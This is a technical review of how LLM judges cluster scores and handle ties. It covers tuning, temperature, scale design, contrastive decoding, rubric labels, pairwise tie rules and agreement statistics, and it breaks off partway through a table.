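Gemma provides the best evidence that tuning can reduce accuracy. After tuning, it became less accurate on the four language pairs where its kurtosis rose to 9.7 or more, and more accurate on the other three. Those four drops were the only ones in the 28 translation comparisons. Across translation and grammar, the tuned version of a model was more accurate in 32 of 40 comparisons, so a developer who went back to an untuned model to avoid clustering would usually get a less accurate judge.

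Among the tuned models, higher kurtosis went with lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.60 for both translation and grammar. Leaving out Gemma's extreme English-to-German result barely changes the translation figure. Sato and colleagues suggest using kurtosis to choose a judge when no human scores are available. But they tested only four tuned models, and weaker judges may tend to cluster their scores more without the clustering causing their lower accuracy.

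All four models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. The companies behind the strongest current models generally don't release untuned versions, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on those models.

### What tuning does to other kinds of answer

Sato and colleagues could not separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference tuning, because they had only the finished models. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) separated them using Tulu, a family of models available at each stage of training. The models were asked to answer surveys as people from different countries would. Before tuning, the model's answers were more spread out than people's, with a spread ratio of 1.22. Supervised instruction tuning lowered the ratio by 0.63, or about half, and preference tuning raised it by 0.05. If judging works the same way, instruction tuning is the more likely cause of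 score collapse.

Narrow answers can also arise without chat training. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that ordinary supervised models trained to predict individuals' survey answers gave answers that varied too little. It attributes part of the narrowing to the task itself, which is consistent with the shrinkage explanation.

A third study, *The Alignment Tax* (2026), asked untuned and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B 200 questions, ten times each, and grouped similarly worded answers. The untuned version's ten answers fell into 9.3 groups on average, and the tuned version's into 3.6. Score collapse also requires a judge to give similar scores to different answers. A judge this repetitive could still tell good answers from bad ones if it repeated a different score for each.

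### Temperature

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of token is. The software divides the model's number for each token by the temperature before converting the numbers into probabilities. If an 8 is nine times as likely as a 7 at a temperature of 1, it is three times as likely at 2 and 81 times as likely at 0.5.

Sato and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 on English-to-German translations and one set of grammar corrections. Higher temperatures reduced the clustering, especially in the models that clustered most. But accuracy on the translations was highest at each model's default temperature, which was 1.0 for Gemma and 0.7 for the others. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities for good and bad answers alike, so it adds variety without adding information about quality.

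The best temperature may also depend on whether the judge reasons first. In 2024, Stureborg and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 judged summaries best at a temperature of 0 when it gave only a score. When it reasoned step by step, its accuracy rose sharply as the temperature increased to about 0.5. They suggest that more varied explanations led to a more robust average score.

### How many points the scale should have

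Changing the scale affected accuracy more than changing the temperature did, but no scale was best for every model. The table shows Sato and colleagues' results for the tuned models on the grammar corrections.

| Model | Kurtosis, 1–5 | Kurtosis, 0–9 | Kurtosis, 1–100 | Correlation, 1–5 | Correlation, 0–9 | Correlation, 1–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | −0.58 | 1.03 | 5.38 | .45 | .43 | .44 |
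| Mistral | 1.95 | 8.49 | 12.09 | .33 | .25 | .33 |
| Llama 3 | 0.73 | 3.51 | 2.24 | .25 | .18 | .18 |
| Qwen2 | 2.13 | 2.20 | 4.63 | .35 | .37 | .30 |

The five-point scale gave the least clustering for all four models, but Qwen2 was more accurate on the ten-point scale. Mistral was equally accurate on the 1–5 and 1–100 scales, although the kurtosis of its scores was about six times as high on the 1–100 scale. On the English-to-German translations, moving from 0–9 to 1–100 raised Gemma's correlation from .08 to .14 and changed the other models' correlations by at most .02.

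In an earlier experiment, Stureborg and colleagues found that GPT-4's ranking of news summaries matched that of human experts most closely when it scored them from 1 to 10. Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings, was .428 on that scale, compared with .339 from 1 to 5 and .383 from 1 to 100. Averaging ten scores on the five-point scale raised its tau to .397, so part of the ten-point scale's advantage over it probably came from having fewer ties.

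In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, score 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. Everyone could use fractions, so a shorter scale did not force more ties. They compared the students' average scores with the models' using the intraclass correlation, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when one group scores consistently higher than the other. It was .853 on the 0–5 scale, .805 on 0–10 and .840 on 0–100.

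These differences are small, and the 0–5 scale had the highest agreement on only four of the six kinds of task. The 0–10 scale was best for open-ended chatbot answers and the 0–100 scale for judging how similar two sentences are. The lower agreement on the 0–10 scale may also come partly from the students, since the six men agreed with one another less on that scale (.836) than on the 0–5 scale (.904). The study measured agreement, so it cannot show whether any of the scales made scores cluster.

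The choice of scale affected scores most on subjective tasks. When the same model scored the same items on all three scales, its scores agreed closely for sentence similarity and toxicity but much less for summaries and chatbot answers. For chatbot answers, the agreement was .87 for Llama-3.3-70B and .48 for Mistral-7B. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that the best range varied with the judge and the data set, so anyone choosing a range has to test several on a sample with human scores.

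### The same scale with different numbers

Shifting a scale without changing its length tests more directly whether a judge favors particular numbers. A scale from 2 to 6 has as many points as one from 1 to 5, so a judge that scores only on quality should give each item a score one point higher on the 2-to-6 scale.

*Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) had Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models score the coherence of news summaries on scales of 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 and 3–7. On the 2–6 scale, two Llama models mostly gave a 4, while Qwen2.5-7B tended to give a 2. Qwen2.5-7B also assigned the highest probability to 2 on the 0–4 scale. A tendency to output 2 would explain both Qwen2.5-7B results. Central tendency or a consistent assessment of the summaries would not, because 2 is the middle of the 0–4 scale but the bottom of the 2–6 scale.

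The smaller Qwen2.5-3B seemed to share this habit, since it gave 2 the highest probability on the 0–4 scale. Its scores on the 2–6 scale are no evidence for the habit, because it failed to give a readable score about 98% of the time, and Fujinuma replaced unreadable scores with the lowest on the scale, which was 2. This replacement did not affect the probabilities.

The numbers used in the scale also affected accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B's rank correlation with human scores was .43 on the 3–7 scale and .26 on the 2–6 scale, although the summaries and the number of choices were the same.

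Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in a newer model, GPT-5-mini. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave the top score to 78.9% of 2,284 answers. If it had scored consistently, it would have given many answers a 7.2 on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, but it gave 58.5% of the answers exactly 7.0. When both scales are converted to run from 0 to 100, a 7.0 becomes 80, so many answers that scored 100 on the first scale scored 80 on the second.

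To check that the range's position or width was not the cause, Kim and colleagues also used a scale from 6.0 to 7.0. They counted the scores that differed by more than 10 points out of 100 from GPT-5-mini's scores on an ordinary 0–100 scale.

| Scale | Scores that moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|
| 6.0 to 7.0 | 16.0% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 81.5% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 59.2% |
| 1.3 to 2.04 | 12.1% |

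The scale from 1.3 to 2.04 looks just as odd but did little harm, because GPT-5-mini often gave a 2.0, which is almost the maximum. A round number that the model often gives causes problems when it lies some way below the maximum.

GPT-5-mini's scores on the 6.2–7.2 scale moved closer to those on the 0–5 scale when Kim and colleagues told it to give the maximum, 7.2, to any fully correct or excellent answer. For mathematics problems, the share of scores that differed by more than 10 points between the two scales fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. For the open-ended prompts of Arena-Hard, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because it is harder to say when an open-ended answer is excellent. Listing every permitted score from 6.2 to 7.2 helped less on both.

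Stronger judges' scores usually changed less when the scale changed. Kim and colleagues compared scores on the 0–5 scale with scores on one from 0.74 to 1.48. Only 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores and 12.7% of GPT-5.4's changed by more than 10 points, compared with 94.0% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Sensitivity to the scale has therefore weakened in some newer models, although evaluators seldom use such an unusual scale and the test is weaker evidence about ordinary ones.

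### Subtracting a smaller model's habits

Fujinuma tried to remove the number habits with contrastive decoding, a method that compares the judge with a smaller model from the same family. The smaller model is a worse judge but may have the same favourite numbers. For each possible score, the method computes

log p_main − λ log p_assistant

where p_main is the judge's probability for that score, p_assistant is the smaller model's, and λ (lambda) sets how much to subtract. The judge then gives the score with the highest result.

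Suppose the judge assigns probabilities of .20, .45 and .35 to scores of 3, 4 and 5, and the smaller model assigns .15, .70 and .15. The judge alone would output a 4. With λ = 0.5, the subtraction is equivalent to dividing each of the judge's probabilities by the square root of the smaller model's. This gives .52, .54 and .90, so the score becomes a 5. The judge gave 4 a much lower probability than the smaller model did, and the method counts that as evidence for a different score.

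The table shows rank correlations with human scores for coherence. The assistants were Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5-3B. Qwen2.5-3B's probabilities were usable even though its written scores were not.

| Judge | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .38 | .31 | .26 | .43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, contrastive | .36 | .39 | .34 | .41 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | .45 | .47 | .31 | .34 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, contrastive | .46 | .47 | .43 | .40 |

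The method helped most on the scales where the judge had done badly and changed little elsewhere, as one would expect if it removes a bias toward particular numbers. But Fujinuma chose λ and the assistant's temperature separately for each scale, using human scores for a tenth of the articles, so some of the gain may come from this tuning.

Contrastive decoding can also lower correlation. When Qwen2.5-7B judged the relevance of summaries, its average correlation fell from .37 to .30. When Qwen2.5-14B judged coherence on the 1–5 scale with the 7B model as its assistant, the correlation fell from .47 to .28. A larger assistant is a better judge, so subtracting its preferences probably removes some accurate judgments along with the scoring bias.

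### Rubric order, labels and reference answers

Other experiments changed how the scale was presented. Li, Dou and colleagues listed the rubric's score descriptions from 5 down to 1 or in random order, or replaced the digits with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral-Small and two Qwen3 models on four sets of answers.

Individual scores changed often. On the largest set, with 2,780 answers, reversing the rubric changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores and 46% of Qwen3-8B's, usually by one point. But the overall distributions stayed much the same for every judge except Qwen3-8B. Judges that had favoured a 4 still favoured the second-best score when it was labelled B.

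This is evidence against a simple habit of writing certain numbers on ordinary scales. If GPT-4o often gave a 4 only because it tends to write that digit, replacing the digits with letters should have broken up the cluster. GPT-4o seems to choose the rating that means "good but not perfect", whatever its label in the prompt. This could still be a habit, but of a different kind from GPT-5-mini's tendency to give 7.0.

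Labels can matter more when a high score means something bad. *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, by James Padolsey of the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, describes tests of how models rate sexism. The same item received an average rating of 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 3.17 on a scale from A to E, where A meant the most sexist. Padolsey suggests that models learn from things like star ratings that high numbers are good, and so are less likely to give them for sexism. The essay gives no sample size for this comparison. The comparison also changed the order of the ratings as well as their labels, since the most sexist rating came last among the numbers but first among the letters.

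Reference answers had the largest effect. Li, Dou and colleagues added a sample answer and its score to the prompt. When that score was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 models tended to give similar scores to the answers they judged. A sample scored 5 did not have this effect, and it consistently gave some of the best agreement with human raters. One badly chosen example can therefore create a new cluster of scores, which may be why the clock-drawing researchers got better results with examples of every score.

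Changing the whole prompt may leave the ranking mostly unchanged. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, two alternative prompts raised or lowered the GPT-OSS judges' scores, but the rankings by average score correlated above .9 across prompts.

### Matching the results to the theories

The idea that models favor particular numbers has the most direct support, because researchers changed the numbers while keeping the quality of the answers fixed. Shifting the scale revealed such preferences in Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5-mini. They explain only some of the clustering, however, since GPT-4o and other judges still clustered their ratings on a normal five-point scale when letters replaced the numbers. Reversing the scale would be a stronger test. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) did this with Gemini, which was predicting how people would rate videos.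 Gemini's predictions were too low whichever way the scale ran, which suggests that the error followed the meaning of the ratings rather than the numbers. But this error was an overall shift rather than clustering, and the study does not report the same test for Qwen, whose predictions clustered around the midpoint.

Sato and colleagues averaged ten sampled scores, which approximates a probability-weighted mean, and the tuned models' scores still clustered around 8. Printing only the most probable score therefore cannot be the main cause of the clustering. Tuning may instead have concentrated the probabilities so heavily on one score that the ten samples were nearly always the same. Step-by-step reasoning can concentrate the probabilities in a similar way.

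The evidence for shrinkage in judges is mostly indirect. Shrinkage should cause more bunching where answers are harder to assess, but Sato and colleagues found less of it for translations from Nepali and Sinhala, languages the models probably knew less well. They suggest this is because the tuning data contained little of either language. These translations may also have varied more in quality, which could explain the wider spread of scores.

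Shrinkage also predicts that a judge will adjust its scores sensibly when it learns what to expect. *Represented but misread* (2026) told models what share of a set of texts was written by AI and measured how much this changed their judgments of individual texts. Untuned models adjusted in the right direction, but by only 6% to 51% of the ideal amount. After tuning, models from five of the six families adjusted too far, and by different amounts for different texts. One speculative explanation in the study is that tuned models treat the stated share as a hint about the expected answer. If judges do the same, telling them that most answers are weak could simply move the cluster of scores down the scale.

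Scores may collapse because the judge has no other answers to compare with. The reference-answer experiments supplied a comparison, but only one answer at a time, which gives the judge a score to copy without showing how widely quality varies. Rilke and Sliwka's experiment is a better test because it used groups of three and five answers. It widened the spread of GPT-5-mini's ratings, though shrinkage could also explain that result.

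| Suspected cause | What researchers changed | What they still have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | The whole process, in four small models | Which data or training target makes judges' scores cluster |
| Number habits | The numbers and labels on the scale | Where the habits come from |
| Printing the most probable score | The number of samples averaged | Whether tuning concentrated the probabilities first |
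| Shrinkage | The stated share of AI-written texts, in a classification task | Whether uncertainty about quality causes bunching in judges |
| No comparison set | Reference answers and group size | Whether comparison itself helps, or the information it provides about quality |

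## Ties when a judge compares two answers

Pairwise comparison takes away the numerical scale, so a judge cannot fall back on a favourite number. It can still fail to separate two answers, and evaluators use the word "tie" for three different results:

- The prompt allows a tie, and the judge declares one.
- The judge grades each answer alone and gives both the same score.
- The judge names a winner in each order, but a different answer wins after the two swap places.

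Only the first is a verdict that the answers are equally good. Evaluators infer the other two, and a judge can give two answers the same score yet still prefer one. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 compared 3,662 pairs of answers that it had given the same score on a 0–100 scale, though the reference ranked one above the other. It could declare a tie, but it named a winner for 97.9% of the pairs, with 78.5% accuracy.

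### How the swap rule records position bias

The swap rule, which counts a preference as a tie if it flips when the answers switch places, goes back at least to MT-Bench, a 2023 set of 80 two-part questions for testing chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice and asked three model judges to compare the two similar answers in both orders. Claude-v1 picked the first answer both times in 75% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 50% and GPT-4 in 30%. The researchers adopted the swap rule in response.

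Suppose one answer is better in each of 100 pairs, and a judge can tell which one in 60 of them. The number of ties depends on what the judge does with the 40 pairs it is unsure about.

| When unsure, the judge | Right in both orders | Recorded ties | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declares a tie | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Always picks the first answer | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Picks at random each time | 70 | 20 | 10 |

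The swap rule cannot distinguish the first two judges. The third is no better at comparing the answers, but it has half as many ties because its two guesses agree half the time.

Position bias can also override a weak preference. Suppose coming first adds half a point to an answer's score on the judge's internal scale. An answer that seems 0.8 points better wins from either position, but one that seems 0.3 points better wins by 0.8 when it comes first and loses by 0.2 when it comes second. The rule records a tie whenever the perceived difference is smaller than the bonus for coming first, because the winner then changes with the order.

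### A threshold for naming a winner

Statisticians built a model with this structure decades before language models. It extends the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a strength π and A beats B with probability π_A / (π_A + π_B), with no ties. In 1967, Rao and Kupper added a threshold. The judge perceives the difference between the answers with some noise, and names a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds the threshold. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives the resulting probabilities:

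P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + κπ_B)

P(tie) = (κ² − 1)π_Aπ_B / [(π_A + κπ_B)(κπ_A + π_B)]

The threshold is the logarithm of κ, which is unrelated to the agreement statistic kappa. When κ is 1, the threshold is zero and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Davidson proposed an alternative in 1970 that assigns a weight of π_A to a win for A, π_B to a win for B, and ν√(π_Aπ_B) to a tie. Each outcome's probability is its weight divided by the total weight. The table shows both models when answer A is three times as strong as B.

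| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | Correct when the judge names a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ties (κ = 1) | 75% | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Rao–Kupper, κ = 2 | 60% | 26% | 14% | 81% |
| Rao–Kupper, κ = 5 | 38% | 56% | 6% | 86% |
| Davidson, ν = 3 | 33% | 57% | 11% | 75% |

Raising the Rao–Kupper threshold turns both right and wrong verdicts into ties, but it removes a larger share of the wrong ones, because noise rarely puts the weaker answer far ahead. The remaining verdicts are therefore more accurate, even though the judge is no better at telling the answers apart. In Davidson's model, if A is three times as likely to win as B, that ratio stays the same however common ties are. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) traces this to an axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, under which the ratio of the two win probabilities depends only on the answers'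 strengths.

### Real differences lost as ties

Search engine researchers have begun to use models instead of people to grade how relevant passages are to a query. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models pairs of passages whose human-assigned grades differed. The models had to pick one passage from each pair, in both orders, and if a model's choice changed with the order, it counted as a tie. The last column below, calculated from the others, gives half credit for each of these ties, because the model is right in exactly one of the two orders.

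| Judge, on queries from 2019 | Right in both orders | Tie | Wrong in both orders | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy if asked once, in random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.6% | 32.0% | 10.4% | 84.7% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.5% | 35.6% | 7.9% | 87.8% | 74% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 50.4% | 43.7% | 5.9% | 89.5% | 72% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 50.6% | 45.4% | 4.0% | 92.7% | 73% |

Results on queries from 2020 were similar. (The study reports a 24% tie rate for Llama, but its other figures imply 30%.) Yu and colleagues conclude that the models are reliable when they express a clear preference and otherwise fail to detect the difference in quality. But the more often a judge tied, the more accurate it was on the remaining pairs, as the Rao–Kupper model predicts for judges that differ mainly in their thresholds for declaring a tie. If the four judges were asked only once about each pair,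 they would be about equally accurate. Qwen looks 8 points better than Llama when ties are excluded, mostly because this removes more of the pairs Qwen found difficult.

A tie may not mean that the model rated the passages as equally relevant. In about 75% of the tied pairs, the model gave its choice a probability above .95 in both orders. A judge with no position bias would have given each passage about .5 if it rated them as equally relevant. Position probably determined many of these verdicts, even for some pairs with a large gap in relevance. The models tied on nearly a third of the pairs that matched a top-graded passage with a non-relevant one.

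### Winners where there is no difference

The opposite failure is to name a winner when neither answer is better. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) names its version of this failure after dark current, the signal that a light sensor gives in the dark. The paper tests for it by showing a judge the same answer twice.

When two answers are identical and consist of ordinary text, judges almost always declare a tie. Four larger judges compared 102 answers with exact copies of themselves under two prompts each. Seven of the eight combinations of judge and prompt produced no false winners, and the eighth, gpt-oss-120b with a neutral prompt, produced two. Zheng and colleagues had already found in 2023 that their judges always declared a tie between identical answers.

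Llama-3.1-8B tied on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts but named a winner in all 80 comparisons of two blank answers. Averaging over the three kinds of input would give a failure rate of 67%, which would wrongly suggest a general fault. Blank answers can also be filtered out before judging.

Differently worded answers of equal quality are harder to avoid. Usami and colleagues wrote 60 pairs in which both answers met the same requirements, and had three judges compare each pair in both orders.

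| Judge | Comparisons with a named winner | Pairs where the same answer won twice | Pairs where the same position won twice | Pairs with a tie in one order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 2 | 58 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.2% | 27 | 32 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.8% | 0 | 5 | 21 |

Llama never declared a tie, yet the swap rule would record ties for 58 of its 60 pairs and make it look almost perfect. The rule would keep Qwen2.5-14B's 27 consistent preferences. These may not all be mistakes, because two answers can meet the same requirements and still differ in clarity. No independent readers confirmed that the pairs were equal. Code allows a stricter test. When three newer judges compared 96 pairs of programs that gave identical outputs on every permitted input, they declared every pair a tie in both orders. Their prompts told them to ignore style and efficiency.

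Some judges also declare fewer ties than people do. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) studied about 5,100 comparisons from Search Arena, a site where people vote on answers from chatbots that search the web. The voters called 20.5% of them ties and rejected both answers as bad in another 11.4%. GPT-4.1 declared a tie in only 4.25%. The prompt may partly explain this, because it described a tie as two answers with the same sources and nearly identical information, and offered no verdict for two bad answers.

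### What stricter prompts do

A prompt that discourages weak preferences should work like a higher threshold for naming a winner. With a stricter prompt, Qwen2.5-32B stopped naming winners between equally good answers. But when one answer met one more requirement than the other, its success rate at spotting the better answer fell from 94% to 50%, and it called a tie in every new miss.

The same model shows the pattern on 204 comparisons from a public benchmark, each with a known better answer. The stricter prompt raised its ties from 1 to 67, while wrong verdicts fell from 35 to 16 and correct ones from 168 to 120. When the model named a winner, its accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, as in the Rao–Kupper example. A higher threshold cannot explain the result for Qwen3.6-35B, whose ties rose from 3 to 14 under the stricter prompt while its wrong verdicts also rose, from 23 to 28. The prompt made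 little difference for two other judges.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined why evaluators tell judges to ignore presentation. When two answers had the same content but one had citations added, GPT-5.5 chose the one with citations 85.8% of the time on one set of questions. A strict instruction to ignore presentation turned all of these verdicts into ties, which is the right result.

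The researchers then gave judges 100 pairs with a real difference. Both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the one with citations left out a step in the supporting evidence. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. The table shows how often judges tied as the prompt became stricter.

| Judge | Pick the better answer | Ignore citation style | Correctness first, then support | Tie if the final answers match |
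|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 9% | 28.5% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.5% | 17% | 21% | 85% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0% | 3% | 57% | 48% |

The last column mostly shows judges following instructions, because that prompt required a tie for exactly these pairs. Under the third prompt, which told judges to use the completeness of the support as a tiebreaker, three of the four still tied on at least a fifth of the comparisons. These ties prevented almost no errors, since the judges had nearly always picked the better answer under the plainest prompt.

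Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost verdicts with a two-step method. The judge first rewrites both answers as plain records without citations, noting any missing support, and then compares the records. With this method, the three commercial judges picked the better answer 97% to 100% of the time, at more than five times the cost of a single comparison. Noting the missing support may already largely determine which answer wins, so the result does not show that the second step became more sensitive.

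### How agreement statistics treat ties

A judge's measured quality can depend heavily on how ties are counted. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on the opening questions of MT-Bench 66% of the time with ties included and 85% with ties excluded. Excluding ties removed more than a third of the votes and raised the agreement expected by chance from 33% to 50%.

Correlations between rankings have the same problem. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, compared several versions of Kendall's tau that researchers had used to evaluate automatic scoring of translations. One version, from 2010, ignores pairs that people tied and treats a tie by the automatic scorer as an error. It gives strange results for these six translations:

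| | Scores | Tau, 2010 version | Pairs judged correctly, including ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | | |
| Scorer 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | .78 | 14 of 15 |
| Scorer 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | 9 of 15 |

Scorer 2 invents differences between four equally good translations and gets a perfect result. Scorer 1 makes one mistake and gets a lower one.

Real rankings changed just as much. A method that asked GPT-4 to score English-to-German translations tied 69.6% of the pairs, and it came first of 18 methods on one version of tau but 15th on the 2010 version. The version on which it came first is undefined when all the scores for a sentence are equal, and researchers normally leave such sentences out of the average. A scorer can therefore benefit from giving equal scores to all the translations of a sentence when they are hard to rank.

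Deutsch and colleagues recommend pairwise accuracy, the share of all pairs that a scorer correctly ranks or ties. But when ties are common, a scorer can reach a fairly high accuracy by tying every pair. People tied 53% of the English-to-German pairs, mostly because neither translation had an error, so a scorer that tied everything was 53.4% accurate. The best real method reached 60.5%. Reporting accuracy separately for tied and ranked pairs shows whether a scorer succeeds only by tying.

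Pairwise accuracy also penalizes scorers that use many decimal places and so almost never tie. Tie calibration corrects for this by treating score differences up to a small cut-off as ties. It tests every difference in the data as the cut-off and keeps the one that gives the highest pairwise accuracy. For scorer 2 above, treating differences of up to one point as ties gains three correct ties and loses two correct rankings, which raises its total from 9 to 10.

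This is a threshold like Rao and Kupper's, but the evaluator applies it after scoring. It can add ties but cannot separate answers that a collapsed judge has scored equally. The best cut-off may also fail on new data. For Chinese-to-English translations, the cut-off chosen on either the 2021 or the 2022 data did not suit the other year's data, probably because people tied 23% of the pairs in 2021 and 41% in 2022. The resulting ties also do not form a consistent ranking. With a cut-off of one point, a score of 1 ties with 2, and 2 ties with 3, but 3 beats 1.

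### When a tie is the right answer

A tie is clearly right when two answers have identical content, and reasonable when careful readers see no winner. Zhao and colleagues built 100 pairs in which one answer was only slightly more specific and the vaguer one had citations. At least one of two human readers chose a tie for 96 of these pairs. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 picked the vaguer answer 50.5% of the time. Adding a warning about citations reduced this to zero and raised its ties from 32.2% to 78.5%.

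The right number of ties also depends on which systems wrote the answers. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models and 21.1% for closely matched pairs. A judge's tie rate is therefore hard to interpret without human votes on the same pairs.

When one answer is slightly better, whether to call a tie or risk a verdict depends on how serious each mistake is. Usami and colleagues propose setting a penalty for each before choosing a prompt. For example, in Qwen2.5-32B's 204 comparisons, a wrong verdict could carry a penalty of 1 and a tie 0.25, with the one unreadable reply counted as wrong. The total is then 35.25 for the neutral prompt and 33.75 for the strict one, so the strict prompt is slightly better. But if the evaluator must pick an answer anyway and tosses a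 coin after each tie, the average penalty for a tie is 0.5. The neutral prompt is then much better, with a total of 35.5 against 50.5 for the strict one.

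## Reading the judge's probabilities instead of its printed score

When a judge gives two answers the same score, it may still assign more probability to higher scores for one of them. If that answer is usually the better one, evaluators can undo part of the collapse just by using these probabilities instead of the printed score.

### What tied scores hide

Ties are common enough for this to matter. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 open models score two answers to each of 5,000 prompts, one answer at a time. They checked whether the answer that GPT-4 preferred got the higher score. The table shows the results for two of the judges. The last two columns can be calculated from the others.

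| Judge and scale | Preferred answer scored higher | Higher or equal | Ties | Correct when the scores differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 92.6% | 42.5% | 87% |
| Llama 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 88.3% | 27.1% | 84% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 85.9% | 69.0% | 55% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 68.1% | 33.8% | 52% |

Llama 70B was usually right when it gave two answers different scores, but on the five-point scale it often gave them the same score. InternLM2.5's 85.9% agreement looks good only because it includes ties. When InternLM2.5 gave two answers different scores, it was barely better than chance. The longer scale made it do so more often, but no more accurately.

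Wang and colleagues tested whether ties like these hide usable preferences. They compared the most probable score (the mode) with the probability-weighted mean, using GPT-4o and three small open models on pairs of answers where the better one was known. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. The comparisons covered all four judges, three ways of asking, five sets of questions, and prompts with and without written reasoning. The table shows results for pointwise scoring without reasoning on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs, with each tie earning half a point.

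| | GPT-4o, 1–9 | GPT-4o, 1–99 | Llama-3.1-8B, 1–9 | Llama-3.1-8B, 1–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that the mode tied | 17% | 20% | 35% | 24% |
| Accuracy of the mean on those pairs | 72% | 73% | 69% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the mode on all pairs | 84.0% | 81.7% | 72.2% | 72.0% |
| Accuracy of the mean on all pairs | 88.0% | 86.7% | 79.3% | 79.3% |

On the 17% of pairs that GPT-4o's mode ties, the mode scores 50% and the mean scores 72%. This adds about 0.17 × 22 = 3.7 percentage points to the mean's overall score, which is nearly all of its 4-point lead on the nine-point scale. On the other pairs, the two methods were within 0.2 points of each other. The mean therefore helps mainly by breaking ties and does little to correct wrong verdicts.

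Newer small judges show the same advantage. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu and colleagues trained a model to combine the scores of six judges with 7 to 12 billion parameters each. Its average rank correlation with human scores was .263 when it received only printed scores, .310 with only probability-weighted scores, and .367 with both.

### Finer scales and cautious averages

With the mode, GPT-4o tied more pairs on the 99-point scale than on the nine-point one, probably because it favours multiples of five. On MT-Bench, it gave an average probability of .036 to each multiple of five and .002 to each number next to one. Rounding the mean to a whole number works better. On the 99-point scale, this tied only 3% of pairs for GPT-4o and 7% for Llama, with accuracies of 86.5% and 78.5%. Someone who needs whole-number scores can therefore keep most of the benefit of using the mean.

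Wang and colleagues also tried a risk-averse mean, which lowers an answer's score if the judge sees a real chance that the answer is bad. For a score X with mean E[X], it is

E[X] − √(E[max(E[X] − X, 0)²])

The risk-averse mean is the mean minus a kind of standard deviation that counts only scores below the mean. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 100% chance of a 4, and another a 70% chance of a 5 and a 30% chance of a 2. The second answer has the higher mode (5 against 4) and a slightly higher mean (4.1 against 4.0). But its deduction is √(0.3 × 2.1²) = 1.15, which lowers its score to 2.95. The first answer has no deduction and stays at 4.0, so it ranks higher on the risk-averse mean.

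The change made little difference. On the nine-point scale, it raised accuracy on RewardBench from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama. On MT-Bench, it added 0.2 points for GPT-4o and subtracted 0.1 for Llama.

### Scores that contradict the judge's own comparisons

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *TrustJudge* that two different judgment distributions can have the same most probable score but different means, as with answers A and B at the start of this report, so the mode can hide a difference that the mean reveals. The proof doesn't show how often this happens. The mean can also hide differences, because a distribution with all its probability on 3 and one split evenly between 1 and 5 both have a mean of 3.

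To measure the effect, the researchers counted how often a judge's scores contradicted its own pairwise comparisons. Their method has the judge score out of 100, then converts the probability-weighted mean of the possible scores back to the original scale.

| Judge | Contradictions, printed score | Weighted mean, as in *G-EVAL* | *TrustJudge* |
|---|---|---|---|
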